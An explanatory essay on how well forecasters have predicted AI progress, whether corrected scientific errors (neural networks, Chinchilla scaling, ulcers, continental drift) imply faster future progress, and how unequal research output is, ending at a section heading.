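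In the survey of researchers reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts has asked a larger group four times for the year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the answers were 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024.

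Nobody can score these dates yet, but the revisions suggest that researchers were slow to react to new evidence. Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, which moved the forecast date 19 years earlier. People who use all the available evidence should revise their estimates in either direction about equally often, but all three revisions here were towards an earlier date. Three revisions are few, though, and 12 of the 19 years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, soon after ChatGPT appeared. The respondents also changed from one survey to the next.

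The wording of the question matters more than any of this. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 round, respondents expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but did not expect even odds of automating every occupation until 2116. In the 2024 round the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. The survey's designers can't fully explain the gap, and a forecaster who uses the earlier date should remember that the same people's answers implied the later one.

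For the 2024 sample, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. Because the leading AI companies now publish less, the sample probably under-represents their researchers, who know the most about unreleased models.

### Forecasts that have come due

Shorter-term forecasts give a better test because we can compare them with what happened. The widest in scope come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at predicting world events. Superforecasters do well on ordinary questions. A 2015 study, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found them as reliable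 about events 300 days ahead as regular forecasters were about events 60 days ahead.

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both did badly on AI, and the superforecasters did worse. Longterm Wiki, in a summary written by a language model, reports that superforecasters had given the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. These figures cover only outcomes that occurred, so they favour forecasters who expected a lot to happen, but an average as low as 9.7% still suggests that superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Long practice at predicting elections and wars may teach people that dramatic change is rare, but it was not rare in AI after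 2022.

Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better, at least over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Most of the forecasters had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected human-level AI by 2030.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
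| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems, human expert = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
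| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Where two starting figures appear, the higher one came with OpenAI's o3, which the company announced as the survey was going out.

The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen forecasters gave and found that many had not extended the existing trend, arguing instead that the test looked hard or that companies would be reluctant to publish alarming scores. The revenue forecasts were wrong for a different reason. Many forecasters did extend a trend, doubling or tripling revenue, but the companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024, $6.4 billion, would have given only $19 billion.

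People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate on these questions than people who expected it later. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's point that predicting a score is different from knowing what it means.

### The grading of AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made an unusually large number of checkable predictions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared them with events and expressed each result as a pace. For example, if a measure took nine months to rise as much as the scenario predicted for six, its pace was two-thirds. Across the numerical predictions, the measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%.

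Results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%, and AI's help with research also lagged. For time horizons, the pace was either 104% or 66%, depending on whether one grades the scenario's published curve, which contained an error, or the curve the model was supposed to produce. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work. A different way of averaging would have given them 75% or 84% in February.

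Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's review of Anthropic to put AI's contribution to the speed of research five months ahead of the scenario, reversing the earlier grade. The reversal depends on METR's uncertain estimate, but it suggests that a grade for the first year is little help in predicting the second. Applying the 65% pace to the rest of the scenario would have moved its takeoff, the run from fully automated coding to superintelligence, to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

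### Todd's comparison and his own mistakes

In the most recent assessment, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, while experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

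AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) appears to contradict Todd about the optimists. By September it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as misses, including Geoffrey Hinton's view that radiologists would soon be obsolete and Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code. But the site chooses the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and it marks a prediction as a miss whether it came true three months late or never. Todd asked how late the events were, which is more useful for deciding how much to discount a company's claims. Hinton's prediction was off by more than a few months, since the site had it due in 2021 and radiologists are still in work.

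Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% by the end of 2025.

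He traces these errors to two causes, the more important being his choice of trend. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old rate and the new one. On the ECI, the halfway rate was about 11.5 points a year, and a forecaster using it would be about five points too low after 18 months. By the usual rule that a model's time horizon doubles with every five points, that forecaster would expect horizons half as long as they turned out to be. Using the halfway rate was a sensible hedge in case the faster progress was temporary, but it continued.

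His other mistake was about scale. Todd had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, although on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. A score can't keep doubling past 100%, so the S-curve rule suits tests better. FrontierMath went from 2% to 41% during 2025, a 34-fold rise in the ratio of problems solved to problems unsolved. Another 34-fold rise would put the score at 96% at the end of 2026, very close to the result. Even on the right scale, a forecast depends on its starting point. A forecaster who started from o3's 24% would have found that the ratio only doubled, and would have predicted about 60%.

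### Unsolved mathematics

The largest misses came on a question with no past data series to extrapolate. The Millennium Prize Problems are famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In the December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem of that kind around 2054, according to Todd. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)*, 339 experts gave a median chance of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower.

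In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians have yet to validate it, which could take years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems. If the result stands, the survey's date was 28 years too late. The panel's forecast of 60% by 2040 is harder to fault, because 2040 has not arrived. But if the chance were the same every year, 60% over fifteen years would mean only about 6% in any one year. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

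He says he expected FrontierMath to take longer to saturate, and thought there might be a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. This was a reasonable guess, and many experts must have made a similar one. But the test scores predicted later progress better than the experts' sense of what the tests left out.

### Judgement against the trend

Human forecasters have done worse than a trend line mostly when they argued that the next step would be hard. This happened with Cybench and with mathematics, and experts similarly underestimated how fast energy costs would fall. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in a forecasting tournament with cash prizes also underestimated progress on benchmarks. But they overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications, so they weren't simply pessimistic about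 AI.

Judgement has done better at predicting what high scores would lead to. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. Forecasts that converted test scores directly into economic growth would have been badly wrong. Moravec made this kind of error, and the slow progress that Naam finds on companies' internal research tasks may be another case. Mathematics is the important exception, because scores there did carry over.

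Forecasts of time horizons differed mainly in which past trend they extended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had an 80% horizon of perhaps 10 to 15 minutes. Doubling every 207 days from there gives about two hours at the end of 2026, and doubling every 131 days gives six to nine. Most forecasters expected three hours, which AI passed in April. Todd expected six, with a range of five to nine, which seems on track. He did better than the others by putting more weight on the recent rate, though he could not have known from the series in 2025 that this was correct.

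The choice is harder for longer-range forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain why they stopped relying on time horizons alone to predict when coding will be automated. They could not say what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. People also disagree about whether the trend should curve upwards as computing power grows, and their answers lead to "vastly different predictions". In August the group added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, but three months later METR's report still led them to bring their dates forward sharply.

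In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this revision was overdue but somewhat too large. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and asks why forecasters needed METR to believe what the companies had been saying for months. If he is right, the forecasters made the same mistake as the survey respondents, who moved their dates only after a public surprise.

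Almost all of these scored forecasts date from 2022 or later, and they are far from independent. FrontierMath, Cybench, time horizons and revenue all beat expectations because of the same acceleration in 2024. A forecaster who concludes that experts always underestimate AI progress is generalising from roughly one event, and in 2010 would have drawn the opposite conclusion from Moravec's forecast.

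## Early mistakes and how much they slowed their fields

One reason to expect a field to progress faster than it has in the past is that it has corrected the mistakes that held it back. This argument requires evidence that the mistakes slowed progress, which is harder to find than evidence that they were mistakes.

An early mistake slowed a field only if researchers could have progressed faster without it, using the tools of the day. Victorian scientists lost very little by ignoring Charles Babbage's 1837 design for a programmable computer. Hooker (2020) explains in *The Hardware Lottery* that Babbage couldn't get parts made precisely enough, and that the technology to build such a machine appeared only around the Second World War.

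### Neural networks after 1969

AI's most famous alleged mistake is its neglect of neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early one, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold.

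A perceptron with one layer cannot compute even "exclusive or", which is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. The perceptron outputs yes when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold t. To output yes for either input alone, both weights, w₁ and w₂, must exceed t, so their sum exceeds 2t. To output no when both inputs are off, t must be at least 0, so 2t is at least t. With both inputs on, the sum therefore exceeds t, and the perceptron wrongly outputs yes.

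A second layer solves this problem, but in the 1960s nobody had an efficient way to train one. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved several limits of single-layer machines. They also gave their "intuitive judgement" that extending these machines to more layers would be "sterile". That judgement was wrong, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks with many layers.

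Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed people who had been involved and found that much of the damage to the field came before *Perceptrons*, the book popularly blamed for killing it. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks in 1966, when its funding ran out, and the engineer Bernard Widrow had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. Rosenblatt carried on, but his main funder, the Office of Naval Research, could offer only about $40,000 to $50,000 at a time. The military agency ARPA could offer millions, but it had chosen to back symbolic AI, which builds programs out of explicit rules. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people came to read the book as a verdict on all neural networks because symbolic AI had become the established approach.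 Papert (1988), who co-wrote the book, compared the standard history to a fairy tale.

This explains why researchers left, but the test depends on how far they would have got if they had stayed. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a larger machine would have been pointless because the technology to build it did not exist.

Rough calculations partly support him. A commenter on LessWrong's *the perceptron controversy* estimates that training TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon network of the 1990s, took 2 × 10^13 operations. The commenter concludes that $10,000 of hardware could have trained it in about a day in 1970, but assumes a price for computing power that is far too low. The CDC 7600, the fastest computer of that time, cost about $5 million and performed perhaps 10 million operations a second, so it would have needed more than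 three weeks.

A network that read handwritten zip codes in 1989 had about 10,000 weights and trained for three days on a workstation. If the speed of a computer at a given price doubled every two years, the same training on the same budget would have taken 96 days in 1979 and more than eight years in 1969. Better funding in the 1970s might therefore have produced small, useful networks up to ten years earlier, but hardly twenty.

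Researchers returned to neural networks in the late 1980s, once many had learned of backpropagation, a method that traces an error back through the layers to adjust each weight. At the time, Popular Science, quoted in *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, credited the revival to cheaper memory and faster computers as well as better learning methods. The belief that nobody could train a network with several layers was gone by 1990, but neural networks did not become the leading approach until about twenty years later, in the early 2010s. Some of the old hostility had survived, and *Neurons spike back* (2018) describes how symbolic researchers long mocked and ostracised people who worked on neural networks.

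### Hardware and hand-built knowledge

Hooker attributes most of that delay to what she calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications. Ordinary processors did these slowly because they spent so much time moving numbers to and from memory. Graphics chips, made for video games, can do many multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

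If the test is applied strictly, the sceptics are excused, because large neural networks did not work on the computers they could buy. But researchers also influence which computers manufacturers build. Several parallel machines of the 1980s, such as the Connection Machine, were designed for the logic languages that suited symbolic AI. If more people had believed in neural networks, someone might have built suitable chips earlier. Even so, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to produce, and graphics chips were affordable because gamers bought so many of them. Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

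The computer scientist Richard Sutton blames researchers' choices more directly. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argues that AI researchers repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods able to use more computing power kept outperforming those programs. In chess, for example, programs that relied on massive search overtook programs that imitated human understanding.

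Sutton says, though, that built-in knowledge usually helps in the short term. A researcher with a three-year project and a fixed computer may have been right to use it, and the mistake was failing to plan for cheaper computing. Speech recognition is a clearer example of an early mistake. In the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, even with the computers available then, so researchers who kept to the older approach lost time.

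Experiments on language models also suggest that some good ideas are useless at small scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates advances that depend on large amounts of computing power from advances that help at any size. The most important advances tended to depend on computing power, and in a small model they had no effect or made performance slightly worse. A scientist who tried such an idea in 1995 and abandoned it would have read the evidence correctly.

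Better ideas would sometimes have helped on old machines too. Today's techniques would have cut the error rate of the 1989 zip code network by about 60% on the same data, though training would have taken about 12 days instead of three. But researchers went without these techniques mostly because nobody had invented them yet, not because they shared a false belief. Every field lacks ideas it will have later, so this is no reason to expect a field to speed up.

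### Probability in the 1980s

The hostility to probability that Hanson met in 1991 was so strong that specialists had founded their own conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), to have somewhere to publish. Some of this resistance had a technical basis. A program that reasons about 20 yes-or-no facts needs a probability for every combination of them, which is more than a million numbers (2^20 − 1). Nobody could supply that many, and 40 facts would require about a trillion.

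Judea Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* gave a general way to avoid storing a probability for every combination of facts. If each fact depends directly on only a few others, a program can store the probabilities for those links and calculate the rest. With 20 facts that each depend on at most three others, it needs at most 20 × 2^3 = 160 numbers. Avoiding probability probably didn't slow researchers much before methods like this existed, but it did afterwards.

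Hanson's recollection does not fit well with the theory that a field speeds up when it drops its errors. He thought progress in his area had slowed over a thirty-year period, because he counted Pearl's book as such a big advance. By his account, the biggest step came while much of AI still resisted probability, and progress did not speed up after the field accepted it. This is only his impression, although a few other veterans shared it.

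### Too little text for each model

In these older cases, people have to guess what would have happened without the mistake. A mistake about language models between 2020 and 2022 is easier to assess because researchers later trained models with and without it, using about the same computing power.

Developers can spend a training budget on a larger network, with more parameters (its adjustable numbers), or on more text, measured in tokens (word fragments). Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times the budget to make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Other developers largely followed this advice, as the table shows.

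| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each when the computing budget grows tenfold. They then used about as much computing power as Gopher had taken to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

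Their formula makes it possible to estimate the cost of the mistake. They modelled a network's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, as

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. With the original fitted constants (A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), Gopher's removable loss is about 0.30. The best split between parameters and tokens reaches the same loss with about a quarter of the computing power. Epoch AI later refitted the formula to the same experiments and found a saving closer to half.

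*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Using two to four times as much computing power as necessary is therefore equivalent to losing about 8 to 17 months of normal progress in algorithms. The mistaken advice lasted 26 months, from January 2020 to March 2022, and without it algorithms would have advanced perhaps 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast over that period.

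This case clearly passes the test, since the correction required no new hardware. Kaplan's group had used the same training schedule for every model, which understated how well models could do with less text, and many of its models were tiny. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that the group left some parameters out of its count, which distorts the results most for small models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) nearly reproduced the 2020 result by copying the group's counting and training methods.

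The exact ratio of training text to parameters matters less than the 2022 correction suggested. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) presents preliminary evidence that performance depends mostly on total computing power, and cites the strong Llama 3 models, which were trained on ten times as much text as the 2022 rule recommends. The two findings are compatible if too much text hurts performance only slightly but too little hurts it a lot. The 2022 formula predicts that a model with Chinchilla's computing budget and 200 tokens per parameter would do about as well as Chinchilla, while Gopher, with about one token per parameter, would do much worse.

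### Continents, ulcers and Alzheimer's disease

The rejection of continental drift, geology's best-known mistake, probably delayed the field less than is commonly thought. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed the idea in 1912, and most geologists, especially in America, rejected it until the 1960s. Wegener had matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic, but the forces he proposed were far too weak to move a continent. He also tried to measure the drift from repeated readings of Greenland's longitude. His estimates were metres a year or more, when the true rate is about two centimetres. Detecting the real movement would have taken centuries with instruments that could be wrong by several metres.

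The decisive evidence for continental drift came from surveys of the ocean floor, which depended on sonar and magnetic instruments that improved greatly during and after the Second World War. Even if geologists had accepted drift in 1930, they could not have done these surveys. They could have done more to map how the southern continents once fitted together, as the South African geologist Alexander du Toit did, so rejecting drift slowed the field somewhat. It probably delayed the full theory of moving plates by a few years at most, far less than the half-century between Wegener's proposal and its acceptance.

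Stomach ulcers are a much clearer case of lost time. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers on acid and stress. In 1982 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren grew a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* from patients' stomachs. Later trials showed that killing it usually stopped ulcers from coming back, but a US National Institutes of Health panel did not recommend antibiotics for infected ulcer patients until 1994.

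Much of what was needed to link bacteria to ulcers existed decades before the link was established. Pathologists had seen bacteria in stomachs since the nineteenth century, a stain that shows them clearly dates from the 1920s, and antibiotics became widely available in the 1940s. But a 1954 study of more than a thousand stomach samples found no bacteria, and many doctors considered the question settled. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, was already treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958. Growing the bacterium would have been difficult before laboratories improved their methods for low-oxygen species in the 1970s, but doctors could have tested antibiotics without growing it. The error could easily have delayed effective treatment by twenty years or more.

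Researchers still disagree about whether the amyloid hypothesis was an error. It holds that a build-up of the protein fragment amyloid-beta in the brain sets off Alzheimer's disease. Critics say that funders and journals favoured it for decades at the expense of other ideas, while drug after drug failed. In 2024 *Nature* retracted an influential 2006 paper on one form of amyloid because of manipulated images.

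Drugs that remove amyloid have since had some success. In a trial reported in 2022, lecanemab slowed patients' decline by 27% over 18 months, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. American regulators approved it in 2023 and a similar drug, donanemab, in 2024. Both can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, and doctors disagree about whether patients notice the benefit. Amyloid therefore seems to play a part in Alzheimer's, but removing it after symptoms appear helps only a little. Trials that treat people before symptoms begin may show whether doctors have been acting too late or whether amyloid is one cause among several.

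The test also lacks a comparison for amyloid, because no rival approach has yet produced a treatment that slows Alzheimer's more. The earlier failures were also partly due to poorer tools. Before brain scans could detect amyloid, some trials enrolled a substantial minority of patients who did not have it.

### Wrong constants and sleeping papers

Individual stories of costly errors attract attention because they are dramatic, so they are weak evidence of how common such errors are. Measurements of physical constants give a more systematic record. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared old published values with better later ones and found that physicists consistently understated their errors. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% had 98% ranges that missed the later value, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets of measurements, between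 7% and 57% missed, with a median of 14%.

Measurements of the speed of light show how such an error can last. Between 1935 and 1941, several measurements agreed on a value about 17 kilometres per second too low, and a leading summary of the evidence gave an uncertainty of only about 4 kilometres per second. Physicists tend to search longer for mistakes when their results differ from the accepted figure, so a wrong value can bias later measurements towards it. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) notes that the low values led some physicists to propose that the speed of light was changing.

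The error was only 0.006%, so it can hardly have delayed physics much, and microwave equipment from wartime radar work helped to correct it within about ten years. It still matters to a forecaster because physicists were this overconfident despite having unusually good ways to check one another. A field with weaker evidence should therefore be slow to conclude that it has found its own mistakes.

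Papers that go unnoticed for decades, which researchers call sleeping beauties, are another possible sign of error. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) measures them with a "beauty coefficient". It draws a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year (year zero) to its citations in its best year. For each year in between, it divides the shortfall below the line by that year's citations, or by one if there were none, and adds up the results. A paper with no citations through year nine and 20 in year ten scores 90, while one whose citations rise by two a year from zero to 20 scores zero.

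Scores range continuously from mild to extreme, so the number of papers that count as sleeping beauties depends on the cutoff. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan reports that for the most neglected papers, the chance of a late awakening falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) identifies 1,196 pairs of papers that others began citing together only after a long delay.

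These counts can't show how much progress a field lost. The most extreme sleeping beauties often became famous through a different discipline, whose researchers may have found a use for an idea that the original field had no reason to pursue. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) lists conservatism, misjudgement and a discipline that has yet to mature as causes of delay. Only the first two are errors in the sense of the test. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, for example, went largely unnoticed from 1866 until 1900, but during those years biologists learned much of what they needed to interpret it, including how chromosomes divide. These studies also leave out good papers that nobody ever rediscovered, which biases the counts in the other direction.

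### Whether corrected errors mean a faster future

Some errors clearly slowed their fields, as with ulcers and the 2020 scaling advice. But correcting them makes future progress faster than past progress only if the field now makes fewer errors, or errors that slow it less.

Suppose a serious mistake halves a field's rate of progress, and the field is slowed by one half the time. Its average rate will be 75% of what it would be without errors. When researchers correct one mistake, they move faster until the next one slows them, and the long-run average stays at 75%. Extrapolating this average already accounts for errors and their correction. If the field stopped making mistakes, it would move only a third faster than its average.

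Correcting an error can even make a field's past rate of progress overstate its future rate. When developers adopted the 2022 advice, they got a large gain from the same computing power, and that gain appears in the record as algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates, partly by extrapolation, that the switch to a new network design, the transformer, and the rebalancing of model size and training text could together explain most of the algorithmic progress in language models between 2017 and 2023. Developers can correct that mistake only once, so a forecaster who extends the 2017–2023 rate assumes they will keep finding improvements of similar size.

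Today's errors are also much harder to see than past ones, because we recognise an error only once someone has corrected it. The recent past therefore always looks cleaner than the distant past, even if mistakes are just as common. Current errors are hard to see even for people inside a field. After the 2012 conference, Hanson wrote that he had few complaints about what researchers were emphasising. That autumn the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, and within a few years much of AI had changed direction.

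AI researchers may now correct mistakes faster. The bad scaling advice lasted about two years, while the pessimism about multilayer networks lasted almost twenty. But researchers could test the scaling advice by training many small and medium-sized models. Mistakes that appear only at the largest scale could last longer because, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, developers usually get only one attempt at their largest models. Leading companies also publish less than they used to, so a correction at one may take years to reach the others.

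Hanson guessed that a better balance of research would at most double the speed of AI progress. This seems a reasonable limit on what a broad field could gain, though Hanson wasn't estimating how much past conceptual errors had slowed progress. The scaling mistake, which affected nearly every major language model, slowed algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6, and algorithms supplied only about half of the growth in effective computing power. The guess fits narrow fields badly. Doctors treating ulcers, for example, went from managing a chronic disease to curing most cases. In a broad field, progress in some areas partly offsets errors in others.

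Progress in language was six to eight times as fast in the decade after the 2012 change of direction as in the twenty years before, but this doesn't necessarily refute him. The computing power behind the largest models grew about tenfold a year for much of that time, and the ideas that succeeded mostly needed large budgets. Nobody has separated the effect of better-chosen ideas from the effect of larger budgets.

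When a field has recently corrected a real error, a forecaster should usually expect a one-time jump and then a return to the old rate. For example, if the correction cuts the computing power needed to a quarter, the jump is about nine ECI points by Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, or roughly seven months of progress at the recent pace of 16 points a year. To expect a lasting increase in the rate, the forecaster would need evidence that the way the field finds its mistakes has changed, perhaps because experiments have become cheaper or newcomers are less attached to the old ideas.

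## How unequal research output is, and who holds the lead in AI

Besides correcting its mistakes, a field might speed up or slow down by gaining or losing exceptional people. The usual argument for this starts from the fact that some scientists publish far more than others.

### Who writes the papers

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka proposed that the number of authors with k papers falls as 1/k². For every 100 authors who publish once, about 25 publish twice and 11 publish three times. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, or about 1.645, the share of authors with k papers is

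0.61 / k²

Lotka's law states that the number of authors who publish n papers is proportional to 1/n², which implies that 61% of authors publish only once. Lotka's own data came close, with 58% in an index of chemistry papers and 59% in a history of physics. Other fields fit less well. Miranda Pao tested 48 sets of data in 1986 and found that most followed a power law, but with exponents from about 1.8 to 3.8 rather than always 2. Exponents in that range imply that between about half and nine-tenths of authors publish only once.

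In the 1960s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price made the bolder claim that half of a field's papers are written by a number of people equal to the square root of its total number of authors. In a field of 10,000 authors, 100 people would write half the papers. Price's law follows from Lotka's only if there is no limit to how much one person can write, and in this example the most productive author would need about 6,000 papers. If nobody writes more than 300, the top 100 authors produce only 28% of the papers, and it takes about 450 people to produce half. Paul Nicholls tested Price's law on dozens of datasets in 1988 and found little support for it.

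Research output is less concentrated than Price thought, and the number of papers someone writes is a poor guide to how much they advance the field. If Price's law were true and the top authors did the important work, the law would matter to a forecaster, because a field that grew a hundredfold would have only ten times as many top authors. In the research model, λ, which measures how well extra effort adds up, would then be 0.5.

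### Ordinary researchers or an elite

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote around 1930 that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people, because specialisation lets someone with narrow training and a reliable method produce useful results. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole named this the Ortega hypothesis and tested it in 1972 by looking at which work physicists cited. They found that even ordinary physicists mostly cited a small elite. They concluded that few physicists contribute to progress, and suggested that having fewer scientists might not slow science much.

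Lutz Bornmann, Félix de Moya-Anegón and Loet Leydesdorff ran a much larger test in 2010, using papers published in 2003 across the life, health, physical and social sciences. In every field, highly cited papers referred to earlier highly cited work more often than medium-cited papers did. Under the Ortega hypothesis, highly cited papers should draw on work of middling impact as often as other papers do, so the result supports the rival view that important work builds on important work.

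Both studies used citations to identify important work and what it built on. Scientists often cite a famous paper because it is famous, and they rarely cite the technician who made an instrument work or the colleague whose failed experiment saved them a year. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts compared 15 papers on the history of genetics with the work that had evidently influenced them, and found that the papers cited only about 30% of it. If the uncited influences come mostly from ordinary researchers, citation studies will exaggerate the elite's contribution.

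### How much is luck

A small elite could also owe some of its position to luck. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016) studied nearly 2,900 physicists, as well as scientists in several other disciplines, and found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. Scientists often do their best-known work fairly early because that is when they publish most.

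Their model of a paper's impact is

citations after ten years = Q × p

Here Q measures a scientist's ability and stays roughly constant through a career, while p is luck, which varies from paper to paper and has the same distribution for everyone. Suppose, roughly in line with the estimates for physicists, that the standard deviation is 1 for the logarithm of p and 0.5 for the logarithm of Q. Luck then accounts for about 80% of the variation between papers, and a paper by an average scientist will beat one by a scientist in the top 2–3% for ability about 24% of the time.

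The success of a scientist's best paper also depends on how many papers they write. Under the same assumptions, an average scientist who writes 100 papers will typically have a best paper as highly cited as a top scientist's best of ten. Luck may not be spread evenly over a career, however. Lu Liu and colleagues found in 2018 that a scientist's few best papers tend to appear close together, in "hot streaks".

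Some scientists are consistently better than others, but the list of people behind the greatest discoveries would be quite different if history ran again.

### What citations can't show

Even a perfect record of who made each discovery wouldn't show what would have happened without them. Suppose five teams are looking for the same result, and each has a 20% chance per year of finding it, treated as a constant rate. The average wait until one of them finds it is one year, or 15 months with four teams. Each team therefore speeds up the discovery by only three months on average, but the winner gets all the citations. If just one team were looking, the average wait would be five years, and without that team nobody would find the result. The citation record could still be the same as with five teams.

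Independent discoveries suggest that the first situation is common. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately, including calculus and natural selection. Their list doesn't show how common duplication is, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person could have made. A better test is to see how a field progresses after losing some of its leading researchers, as has occasionally happened through deaths and political expulsions.

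### The frontier is the best of many tries

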